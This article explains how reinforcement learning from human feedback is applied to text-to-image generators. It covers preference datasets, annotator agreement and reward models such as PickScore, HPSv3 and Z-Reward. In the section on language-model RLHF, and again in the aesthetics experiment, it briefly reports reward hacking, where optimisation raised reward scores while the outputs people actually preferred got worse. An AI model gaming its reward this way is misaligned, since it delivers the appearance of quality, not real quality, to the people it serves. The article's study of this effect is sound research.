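# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for text-to-image models: single scores versus region-level and word-level feedback

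## How RLHF works, and what is different about an image generator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. The method suits goals that are hard to write down but easy to recognise, such as a helpful answer or an attractive picture. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component of post-training, the methods developers apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text.

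Around 2023, researchers adapted RLHF from language models to text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt. They kept most of the vocabulary and much of the mathematics.

### The three stages for language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, an objective only loosely related to usefulness. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. Their work on summarizing Reddit posts set the pattern for RLHF on language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to many kinds of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built from GPT-3.

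Training begins with demonstrations, which are examples of good outputs that the model learns to imitate. This gives it roughly the right behaviour before people start comparing its outputs. Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers and used about 13,000 prompts in this stage.

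In the next stage, people compare the model's outputs. For the summaries, a labeler read a post and picked the better of two candidates, and Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such choices. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves effort because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. A reward model then learns from the pairs. It is usually a copy of the model from the demonstration stage with a new final layer that outputs a single number (a scalar reward) instead of a next word.

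Nobody tells the reward model which number is right for a given answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, supplies the link between numbers and choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% probability that a person prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs, to make people's choices as probable as possible under the model. If the reward model puts A ahead by 1 and the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

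This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so the absolute level has no meaning. The formula also does not include the reason for a choice, so a person who rejects B for one false sentence supplies the same data point as a person who rejects it for its tone.

People also disagree about which output is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the other labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, roughly as well as a second person would.

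In the last stage the model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Both teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model. The objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The prompt is x and the output is y. The model in training is π, which reinforcement-learning papers call the policy, and π₀ is the same model before this stage of training. E is the average over prompts and outputs. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' output distributions differ. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over outputs from π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

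This objective has an exact solution in theory. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the original probability of each output multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.23 multiplies the odds of one output over another by about ten, compared with only about 1.26 when β is 1.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. As they weakened the penalty, labelers at first liked the summaries better. Then quality fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimisation, higher reward went with lower human preference. This is usually called reward hacking.

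With a suitable penalty, RLHF worked well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained on demonstrations alone, the figure was 43%. Labelers also preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

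However, this procedure takes a lot of computation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that every update needs new samples from the current model and that developers must train and run several large models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, avoids these drawbacks by solving the formula above for the reward. The reward becomes β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), plus a term that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The model can then train directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO does need the probability of each whole output, which is easy to compute for text but hard to compute for images.

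### How a generator turns noise into a picture

Most current image generators work by removing noise. To train a diffusion model, developers mix varying amounts of random noise into real images, and the network learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and proceeds through repeated denoising steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current array, and a sampling rule removes part of it. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps per image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely studied open model.

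These steps usually operate on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), an encoder first learns to compress images into a smaller array, the latent grid, and a decoder learns to turn the grid back into pixels. At a compression factor of 8 in each direction, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each holding a few numbers. All the denoising happens in the grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. The grid keeps the picture's layout, so its top left corner corresponds to the top left of the picture.

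The denoising network uses the prompt at every step. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, and cross-attention layers in the network mix information from those vectors into each position of the grid. The weight given to each vector depends on what the position currently contains.

Flow-matching models work much like diffusion models but follow a simpler path between image and noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes them as dominant in image generation. Training draws a straight line between an image x₀ and a noise sample x₁, with points given by (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁. The network learns to predict the line's direction, x₁ − x₀, from a point on the line, the time t and the prompt. Generation starts from noise and steps backward along the predicted directions, using 40 steps by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Unlike many diffusion samplers, standard flow sampling adds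 no fresh noise at each step, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole image.

Reward models for images also rely on models that connect pictures with words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The similarity between two vectors roughly measures how well a picture fits a text. Other predictors use CLIP vectors as inputs, including the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings.

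A vision-language model (VLM) can describe an image or answer questions about it in text. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a VLM called LLaVA to describe each generated image and, without any human labelling, rewarded the generator according to how closely the description matched the prompt.

### What changes when the output is an image

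Comparisons carry over easily to images, because people can choose between two pictures at least as readily as between two paragraphs, and the Bradley–Terry formula works for any pair of outputs. Demonstrations are harder to collect than for text, since few contractors can paint a good picture on request. Developers instead fine-tune on curated collections of existing images, and Clark and colleagues mention LAION Aesthetics as an example. The larger differences are in how the generator produces its output.

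A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a finished answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 make an answer with a probability of 0.009. The KL penalty, PPO and DPO all use such probabilities. A diffusion model does not provide one for a finished picture, because many sequences of half-denoised grids could have led to it. An exact calculation would have to integrate over all the intermediate noise steps (*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, 2026). In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) note that the ratio DPO needs is easy to compute for language models that write token by token but intractable for diffusion models.

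The probability of a single step is easier to compute, because in most diffusion samplers each step draws from a Gaussian distribution with a known centre and spread. Black and colleagues built their reinforcement-learning method on these exact step probabilities. Flow models don't have them unless randomness is added to their steps, as Liu and colleagues do.

Language models and most image generators also build their output in different ways. A language model produces one token after another, and later tokens cannot alter earlier ones, whereas a diffusion or flow model revises the entire grid at every step. Some image generators, such as Show-o and Emu3-Gen, produce a picture piece by piece, so the language-model methods fit them more directly. Rombach and colleagues objected that earlier models of this type used an arbitrary order that ignored much of the grid's two-dimensional structure.

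For both text and images, the reward usually comes only at the end, for the complete summary or the finished picture, and training has to assign credit to the earlier steps. One can identify the token at which an invented fact entered a summary, but a malformed hand doesn't arise at a single step, since its position may emerge in the early steps and its fingers in the late ones. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026), which deals with lettering inside images, similarly observes that the location of the letters is still undetermined in the early steps.

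Image generators have one clear advantage over language models, which is that developers can train them directly on the gradient of the reward. A gradient gives, for each number in a computation, the direction in which a small change would raise the result. A language model outputs "cat" or "dog" with nothing in between, so the gradient cannot pass back through the choice of word. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason developers typically use reinforcement learning for text. Pixel values are continuous, so a reward model that is itself a neural network yields a gradient for every pixel. Clark and colleagues send that gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to adjust the generator's weights. On LAION aesthetic scores, their method was more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues.

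The advantage is limited because a gradient needs a smooth reward, and some useful rewards are counts. For example, Liu and colleagues scored the text on a generated sign by counting the character edits needed to turn it into the requested text. Speed also does not make the reward model more accurate. In the aesthetics experiment, the generators improved at first but eventually produced near-identical, high-scoring images.

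Finally, many image faults occur in a specific place. Suppose that a portrait of 512 by 512 pixels is fine except for a six-fingered hand about 64 pixels across. In a latent grid of 64 by 64 cells, the hand covers 64 of the 4,096 cells, or 1.6%, but a single low score for the portrait counts against all 4,096. The same happens in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each image against others for the same prompt. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* notes that standard GRPO gives flawed and well-formed regions identical credit. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) varies the credit across the image, but warns against excluding the background entirely, because the background contributes to the fidelity of the whole image.

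Images differ from text in degree. A single score for a summary also doesn't show which sentence is false. But a viewer can point to a bad hand in a second, and because the latent grid keeps the picture's layout, a mark on the picture corresponds to known cells in the generator. Some faults have no location in the picture. If the prompt asks for a cat and a dog and no dog appears, every part of the picture may look right, and the obvious thing to mark is the word "dog" in the prompt.

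Two questions remain about RLHF for image generators. The first is whether a pipeline designed around exact probabilities and a fixed order of words still works without them. The second is how much information the pipeline loses by recording only a score, or a choice between two pictures, when the same person could have marked a malformed hand or a word from the prompt that the picture leaves out.

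## Preference datasets built from choices between whole images

The human judgements in RLHF for image generators come mostly from a few public datasets. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) names ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and the Human Preference Dataset (HPD) as the primary source. In all three, a person looks at two or more complete images made from the same prompt and indicates which is better. The datasets differ in who judged the images, what instructions the judges had, and what happened when they couldn't decide.

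Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a labelling company for *ImageReward*. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app and logged the choices of people making pictures for themselves. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) released the dataset HPD v2, which *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended to HPD v3.

| Dataset | Source | Who judged | Prompts | Comparisons | Ties | Reported agreement |
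|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | Trained annotators | 8,878 | 136,892 | Allowed, but yield no comparison | 65.3% between two annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic v1 (training set) | Kirstain and colleagues | 4,375 app users | 37,523 | 583,747 | Recorded as half each | 68.0% between outsiders and the user, with half points for ties |
| HPD v2 | Wu and colleagues | 57 contractors | About 103,700 | 798,090 | None mentioned | 78.1% |
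| HPD v3 | Ma and colleagues | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | From several sources | 1.17 million | Annotators must choose | 76.5% average "convergence" |

The four agreement figures use different definitions, so they do not rank the datasets.

### Rankings by trained annotators

Xu and colleagues took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. They used an algorithm to select 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images.

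An annotator first assigns the prompt to a category and flags it if it is unclear or harmful. The annotator then rates every image from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match to the prompt, and fidelity, meaning whether things look as they should, and ticks checkboxes for specific faults, such as blur or malformed bodies. Finally, the annotator drags the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. Images in the same slot are tied. Nine images make 36 pairs, but at least four must be ties, which leaves at most 32 comparisons. The software rejects a ranking that contradicts the ratings.

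When criteria conflict, the instructions also normally give fidelity and harmlessness more weight than match to the prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for two cats, an image of a single well-drawn cat will usually beat an image of two cats, one of them with five legs, though someone who needed two cats might choose differently.

Applicants had to pass a test of how closely their judgments matched the researchers', and inspectors checked the annotators' work. After two months, Xu and colleagues had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts.

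The annotators reported body problems in about 21% of the images, without marking where the problems were. The reward model never received these reports because it was trained on the rankings alone.

### One Pick-a-Pic comparison, from prompt to record

Kirstain and colleagues argued that paid workers lack the original intent behind a prompt, so they recruited people who wanted images through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team initially capped each user at 1,000 interactions, raised the cap over time, and banned people who judged implausibly fast. In a pilot, they compared showing four images without a tie option, two images without a tie option, and two images with a tie button. The last design gave the best agreement and kept users most engaged.

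One user typed "stunningly beautiful space zombie, insanely detailed, photorealistic, 8k, created with midjourney". The app returned two pictures, one from Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and one from a variant of Stable Diffusion XL. The user picked the Dreamlike picture. After each choice, the app replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chooses again until they change the prompt.

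The main fields of the stored record, which Kirstain lists in *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)*, look like this for the zombie:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| caption | The prompt |
| jpg_0, jpg_1 | The two pictures |
| model_0, model_1 | Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0; a Stable Diffusion XL variant |
| label_0, label_1 | 1 and 0 (a tie would be 0.5 and 0.5) |
| num_example_per_prompt | 15 |
| user_id, ranking_id, created_at | An anonymised user number, a ranking number and a time |

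The record of each choice has no field for the reason behind it, the strength of the preference, or the part of the image or word of the prompt that influenced it. An image of a zombie rejected for its third arm would therefore be recorded the same way as one rejected for its colours.

Records for the same prompt also overlap. A picture that wins five rounds in a row appears as the winner in five records, and the training set averages nearly 16 comparisons per prompt. Researchers can use the user numbers to group choices by person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes the 631 users with the most comparisons and tries to predict each user's further choices, which would not be possible with a pooled dataset of anonymous votes.

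A second version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026), one of many papers that still use it.

### Contractors at larger scale

For HPD v2, 57 contractors ranked sets of images, and Wu and colleagues split each ranking into two-way choices. They took the prompts from DiffusionDB and from photograph captions, and used ChatGPT to clean up the wording. About 28,000 of the images are real photographs, and the rest came from several types of generator, none more recent than Stable Diffusion 2.0. The dataset has 433,760 images. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the number of image pairs, and later papers have copied the error.

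Ma and colleagues thought that HPD v2 lacked high-quality images because its real photographs were mediocre and its generators were ageing. They collected about 5 million pictures from the internet, used an aesthetic model to select 57,759 attractive ones, had VLMs caption these, and used the captions as prompts for generators. They also ran newer generators on the HPD v2 prompts. A further 331,955 images came from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users receive four pictures per prompt and pick one. The dataset includes those choices unchanged.

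For everything except the Midjourney images, annotators saw a prompt with two pictures and chose one. To qualify, they had to match the answers of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Under the guideline, they had to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not judge only by how well the picture fit the text. The ImageReward annotators answered a different question, and Pick-a-Pic users simply chose whichever picture they liked. A developer who pools the three datasets, as Ma and colleagues did to train their own reward model, therefore averages over at least three meanings of "better".

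Annotators chose quickly in two examples that Ma and colleagues print, taking 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average, and the fastest took about one second. In that time they could probably see which picture was prettier, but could hardly count fingers or check a long prompt word by word.

### How much people disagree

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 image pairs from 40 prompts. Two annotators picked the same image 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers who had written the rules agreed with one another 71.2% of the time, with a spread of 11 points either way. A single annotator matched the majority choice only 53.9% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 65.3%, since annotators should agree with a majority more often than with one colleague.

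The usual reference point for language-model data is InstructGPT, whose labelers agreed with each other roughly 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found 77.3% agreement in a separate group who had not taken the screening test. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues report 73% agreement on average, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Average agreement on ImageReward pairs was therefore about as low as the least proficient labelers' agreement on the hardest summary comparisons.

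If every pair in a dataset divides people in the same proportion, this gap in agreement implies a modest difference in how many stored choices go against the majority. When 78% of people favour one image and 22% the other, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%. A split of 84 to 16 gives 73%. With one judge per comparison, roughly 22% of the stored choices in the image data would therefore go against the majority, compared with 16% in the text data.

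It also isn't clear that the disagreement comes from using images. In *HREF* (2024), a later comparison of language-model answers, people agreed only 67.0% of the time on average, and between 59.5% and 74.3% depending on the type of task. *RMB* (2024) reports 70% agreement on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is more harmless. The question people are asked and how similar the two candidates are seem to matter at least as much as whether they are comparing text or images.

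Pick-a-Pic's 68.0% instead measures how well the researchers' friends and colleagues guessed the original user's choice. A correct guess earned one point, and a guess earned half a point if either it or the user's label, but not both, was a tie. Chance on this measure is 56.8%. That figure may come from always answering "tie", which would score 56.8% if about 14% of users' choices were ties. The guessers scored only about 11 points above chance. Kirstain and colleagues attribute this to missing context, since the user had a picture in mind and the prompt conveyed only part of it. If they are right, hiring more careful annotators won't eliminate the remaining errors.

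The agreement figures for HPD depend heavily on how agreement is defined. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement for HPD v2, while Ma and colleagues compute an average convergence of 59.9% for the same dataset. Of the figures in the table, only that 59.9% is comparable with Ma and colleagues' 76.5% for HPD v3.

Collecting several judgements per pair does help. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. In the ImageReward data the corresponding rise was from 65.3% to 73.4%. Ma and colleagues went furthest, with 9 to 19 judgements per pair, and then kept only pairs with a confidence above 95% for training. (Confidence is not the raw share of votes: in one of their examples eight of nine annotators agreed, and the confidence was 0.98.)

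This filter removes genuine disagreement along with noise, because annotators may split over a pair through carelessness, but also because their tastes differ or because each picture has a different fault. The remaining data make people look more unanimous than they are. This is a particular problem for a study of localised feedback, since a panel would tend to split over a pair in which one picture has a beautiful sky and a broken hand and the other is dull but correct.

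Researchers who train on these datasets sometimes assume much less noise than this. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tests a training method by flipping 10% of the preference labels at random, on the grounds that this roughly matches human disagreement. Two ImageReward annotators disagreed on 35% of pairs. Under the even-split assumption above, the rate of disagreement with the majority would still be about 22%, so passing the 10% test is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be if the 10% figure were accurate.

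### Narrow prompts and old pictures

Prompts collected from users of image generators reflect those users' interests. Of the 8,878 ImageReward prompts, 3,360 concern people and 2,407 concern art, together 65% of the total. Many prompts mention Western artists and styles. The annotators worked from machine translations into Chinese and had instructions to look up unfamiliar references with a search engine. Wu and colleagues also documented skewed prompts in DiffusionDB and repeated prompts in Pick-a-Pic.

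Ma and colleagues found that earlier datasets often had more than 100 images per prompt, and kept HPD v3 to fewer than 50 per prompt. They also matched its subjects to those of JourneyDB, a collection of Midjourney prompts. This corrects for chance imbalances in sampling, but the subjects still reflect what Midjourney users like to make.

The age of the images is the more serious problem. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) puts the quality of Pick-a-Pic v2 between that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, which date from 2022 and 2023. Ma and colleagues' reward model gives Stable Diffusion 2.0 an average score of −0.24, Stable Diffusion XL 8.20 and FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model, 10.43. HPD v3 only partly solves the problem, because about 30% of its images come straight from HPD v2, 4.5% come from FLUX.1-dev, and FLUX.1-dev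 is itself old by late 2026. The open-image-preferences-v1 dataset has human choices on images from stronger generators, but it is smaller, with just over 7,000 pairs according to *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025).

Old images matter more because the preferred image in a pair can still be a poor one. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 in which the winner has visible local faults or unnatural colour and the loser is worse. The label is correct as a comparison, but a generator trained on it learns to make the faulty winner more likely. The paper doesn't estimate how common this problem is. The 21% rate of body problems in the ImageReward data suggests that it isn't rare, at least for generators of that period.

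### When a model makes the choice

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and a new generator needs new ones. *Seeing Through Preferences* describes two ways developers now avoid collecting them. One is to have a VLM or another pretrained model simulate a person's preference, which yields synthetic pairs. The other is to sample a large pool of images and rank them with an automated evaluator. Either method can supply pairs from a current generator whenever a developer needs them, so developers don't have to rely on old images.

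People are still involved, but indirectly. If the evaluator is a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic or HPD, its labels are extrapolated from choices people made about older images. If it is a general VLM, its standard for a good image comes from whatever its developers trained it on, and only a comparison with human answers can establish whether people share that standard. *Pref-GRPO* includes one such comparison, in which the majority verdict of five people on 400 items largely matched that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google VLM. However, each item tested whether an image met one stated requirement of the prompt. The result is good evidence that a VLM can detect a missing object, but weak evidence that it can predict which of two images someone would prefer when both contain everything the prompt requested.

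Chen and colleagues build preference pairs without a judge. They take a professional photograph, find its most prominent region with a detection model, and have an old generator repaint that region badly. The photograph counts as preferred and the damaged copy as rejected. They report that, on automated metrics, training with 512 such pairs gives results competitive with conventional preference training. The human judgement comes from the photographer and whoever selected the picture for a gallery. The exact location of the fault is also known, unlike in any of the datasets of human choices described above. Chen and colleagues use this location only to build the pairs, and then train only on which image is better.

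Models also helped build the datasets of human preferences. ChatGPT edited the prompts in HPD v2. For part of HPD v3, a VLM wrote the prompts and an aesthetic model selected the photographs. When Ma and colleagues reused HPD v2 for training, they used another model to choose which human judgements to keep. In Pick-a-Pic, the person who chose between the images had also wanted the picture and written the prompt, whereas the synthetic datasets may contain pictures that nobody wanted. The labels are 1 and 0 in both cases, so developers have to check the documentation to find out whose preferences they record.

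## Reward models that turn a prompt and an image into one score

Training a generator on human preferences requires scores for pictures that nobody has judged, so developers fit a neural network, called a reward model, to recorded human choices and use it to predict those scores. The first reward models for images, from 2023, now serve mostly as baselines for newer ones. Later models are built on much larger vision-language models, and one from June 2026 is built on an image generator. Nearly all of them give each picture a single score.

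### PickScore and ImageReward

Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, on the Pick-a-Pic choices. The score is the inner product of CLIP's vectors for the prompt x and the picture y, times a learned constant T:

s(x, y) = T · (E_text(x) · E_image(y))

A softmax over the scores of two pictures for the same prompt gives the predicted chance that the user picks the first:

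p₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

This equals σ(s₁ − s₂), so it is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Suppose T is 100, and the prompt's vector has an inner product of 0.215 with picture A and 0.200 with picture B. The scores are 21.5 and 20.0, and the softmax gives A an 82% chance and B an 18% chance. The loss is the KL divergence between the user's label and these probabilities. If the user picked A, the label is (1, 0) and the loss is 0.20. If the user picked B, the loss is 1.70, and the update raises B's score relative to A's. A tie has the label (0.5, 0.5) and a loss of 0.26, which shrinks as the two scores get closer.

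Some prompts have far more comparisons than others, so Kirstain and colleagues weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each and took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. The resulting scorer often picked more attractive images than the original CLIP-H did, though they were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

CLIP's image encoder has no access to the prompt, which is a weakness because its single vector has to represent anything a prompt might mention. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues replaced CLIP with BLIP, whose text encoder takes in image features through cross-attention. Words and parts of the image therefore interact before BLIP condenses them, and a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) turns the combined features into a score. ImageReward uses the same pairwise loss, applied to all untied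 pairs in each ranking.

The choice of backbone mattered more than the amount of data. BLIP trained on about 1,000 prompts reached 63.1% accuracy on held-out choices, nearly the same as the 63.0% CLIP reached with about 8,000. With 8,000 prompts, BLIP reached 65.1%. The model overfitted quickly, and Xu and colleagues got their best results by freezing 70% of the transformer layers.

### Scores from vision-language models

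Training a VLM to answer questions about images seems to prepare it better for checking an image against a prompt than training on captions, as was done for CLIP and BLIP. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues took Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, added an MLP that outputs a score, and trained all the parameters on 1.5 million pairs.

HPSv3 also changes what the network predicts. It outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each picture and treats the score as a draw from that Gaussian. The probability that a person prefers A is then the sigmoid of r_A − r_B, averaged over possible draws. In the PickScore example, a score difference of 1.5 gave A an 82% chance. If both scores have a spread of 2, the same difference in means gives only about 68%, and the loss when the person picked B is about 1.1 instead of 1.7. Widening the spread therefore reduces the loss from a careless or contested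 label, with less pressure on the network to reverse its ranking.

Ma and colleagues report that the uncertain scores raised accuracy on the HPD v3 test set slightly, from 76.3% with the ordinary loss to 76.9%. The size of the backbone made a much bigger difference. A 2-billion-parameter version of the VLM reached 66.3%, and CLIP reached 63.5%. On the three older test sets, the smaller VLM did worse than CLIP.

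Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained UnifiedReward, a VLM that answers in words, either with a verdict such as "image 1 is better than image 2" or with a rating of a single image. They used the standard next-word loss on the answer. Wang and colleagues expected skill at one task to carry over to the others, so the 236,000 training examples cover both generation and understanding, for images and video. Fewer than a third of the examples concern generated images. Some of those come from the EvalMuse dataset, whose annotators gave an overall score and marked which elements of the prompt were present. UnifiedReward learns to produce both the score and the marks.

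Developers can use UnifiedReward's pairwise comparisons and individual ratings together to build new preference data. The generator makes several images for a prompt, and UnifiedReward splits them into pairs, picks a winner in each, and then rates every image. The highest-rated winner and the lowest-rated loser become one training pair for DPO. Written ratings are awkward for other purposes because they come in coarse steps and supply no gradient for training the generator.

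### Whether reasoning helps

A VLM that answers in words can also write out its reasoning first. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced UnifiedReward-Think, which works through several criteria before it picks the better of two images. The paper reports that long written reasoning makes the verdicts more reliable, and that a model that has learned to reason this way also does better when it answers directly.

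In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning" in another sense, to mean the ability to tell from a picture which object has which colour, what is to the left of what, and how many objects there are. They tested this by giving the reward model the same image with a correct and an incorrect description. A good reward model should score the correct description higher, and because the image doesn't change, its beauty can't affect the result.

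Most scorers did badly. PickScore and ImageReward were close to the 50% chance level on spatial relations. HPSv3 averaged 76.5% over all the tests, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Su and colleagues say it started from. They conclude that training on preferences weakened an ability the VLM already had. However, Ma and colleagues say HPSv3 started from Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model, so part of the gap may be a difference between the two VLMs.

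Su and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence because the starting model is known. After training on the ImageReward comparisons, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 85.4% to 78.4%, and SmolVLM2, a similarly sized model from another family, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. Changing fewer parameters or averaging the trained weights with the original ones did not solve the problem.

Their explanation is that two images for the same prompt usually differ in attractiveness as well as correctness, so a network can predict many choices from attractiveness alone. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the image and a remainder that depends on how the image fits the prompt:

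r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here x is the image and c is the prompt. When a pair has two images, the training loss depends on the differences in both a and m. When a pair has one image and two prompts, a(x) appears in both scores and cancels, so only m can reduce the loss. Su and colleagues therefore converted existing picture-question datasets into 37,444 pairs that share an image but differ in the prompt, and mixed them with 119,765 ImageReward comparisons. The Qwen3 model's average on the picture-reading tests rose back to 85.3%, and its accuracy on human choices stayed at 66.3%.

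Better picture-reading made the scorer better at selecting images, but not at predicting preferences on the ImageReward test set. When Su and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with SD-Turbo, a fast generator, and kept the top-scoring one, 64.5% of the selected images matched compositional prompts such as "a photo of four stop signs", compared with 62.4% for the next-best scorer. The test set apparently contains too few pairs that depend on counting or position to show this improvement, which is a reason to be wary of judging a reward model by held-out accuracy alone.

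Su and colleagues also tested UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that writes out its reasoning. It matched only 53.6% of the ImageReward choices, compared with 60.0% for plain UnifiedReward. However, they asked it to rate images one at a time, and it was trained only to compare two. The result shows that it is a poor source of single-image scores, which most training methods need. The study didn't test whether written reasoning improves its comparisons.

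### Z-Reward: a distribution over scores

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefit of written reasoning without generating it every time an image is scored. Their annotators rated images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Each level of each scale had 15 to 20 example images, and when images for the same prompt received the same rating, annotators compared them to separate them. A reward model can't work this way, because the examples alone would take roughly 300,000 input tokens.

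Jin and colleagues first trained a 27-billion-parameter VLM as a teacher. It writes out its reasoning about one image on one dimension, then assigns a probability to each possible score. If it gives an image a 10% chance of deserving a 3, 70% a 4 and 20% a 5, the expected score is 4.1. A second image with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% for the same scores has an expected score of 3.8. If the model gave only its most likely score, both images would get a 4.

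The teacher learns partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when its expected scores are close to the annotators' scores and when the gap between two images matches the annotators' gap. Training also uses direct losses on the distributions and the gaps. Jin and colleagues chose to match the gap rather than use the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps pushing the two scores apart. If annotators gave two images 4.0 and 3.5, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.47 when the predicted scores are half a point apart and 0.05 when they are three points apart. Jin and colleagues' loss on the gap is lowest when the predicted scores are half a point apart.

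A 9-billion-parameter student then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from the image and prompt without writing out any reasoning, so it generates one token per score instead of about 750.

| Training method in *Z-Reward* | Writes reasoning when scoring | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| Supervised on scores | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| GRPO | Yes | 86.0% | 77.0% |
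| GRPO plus direct losses (the teacher's method) | Yes | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Imitating the 27B teacher's probabilities | No | n/a | 88.6% |

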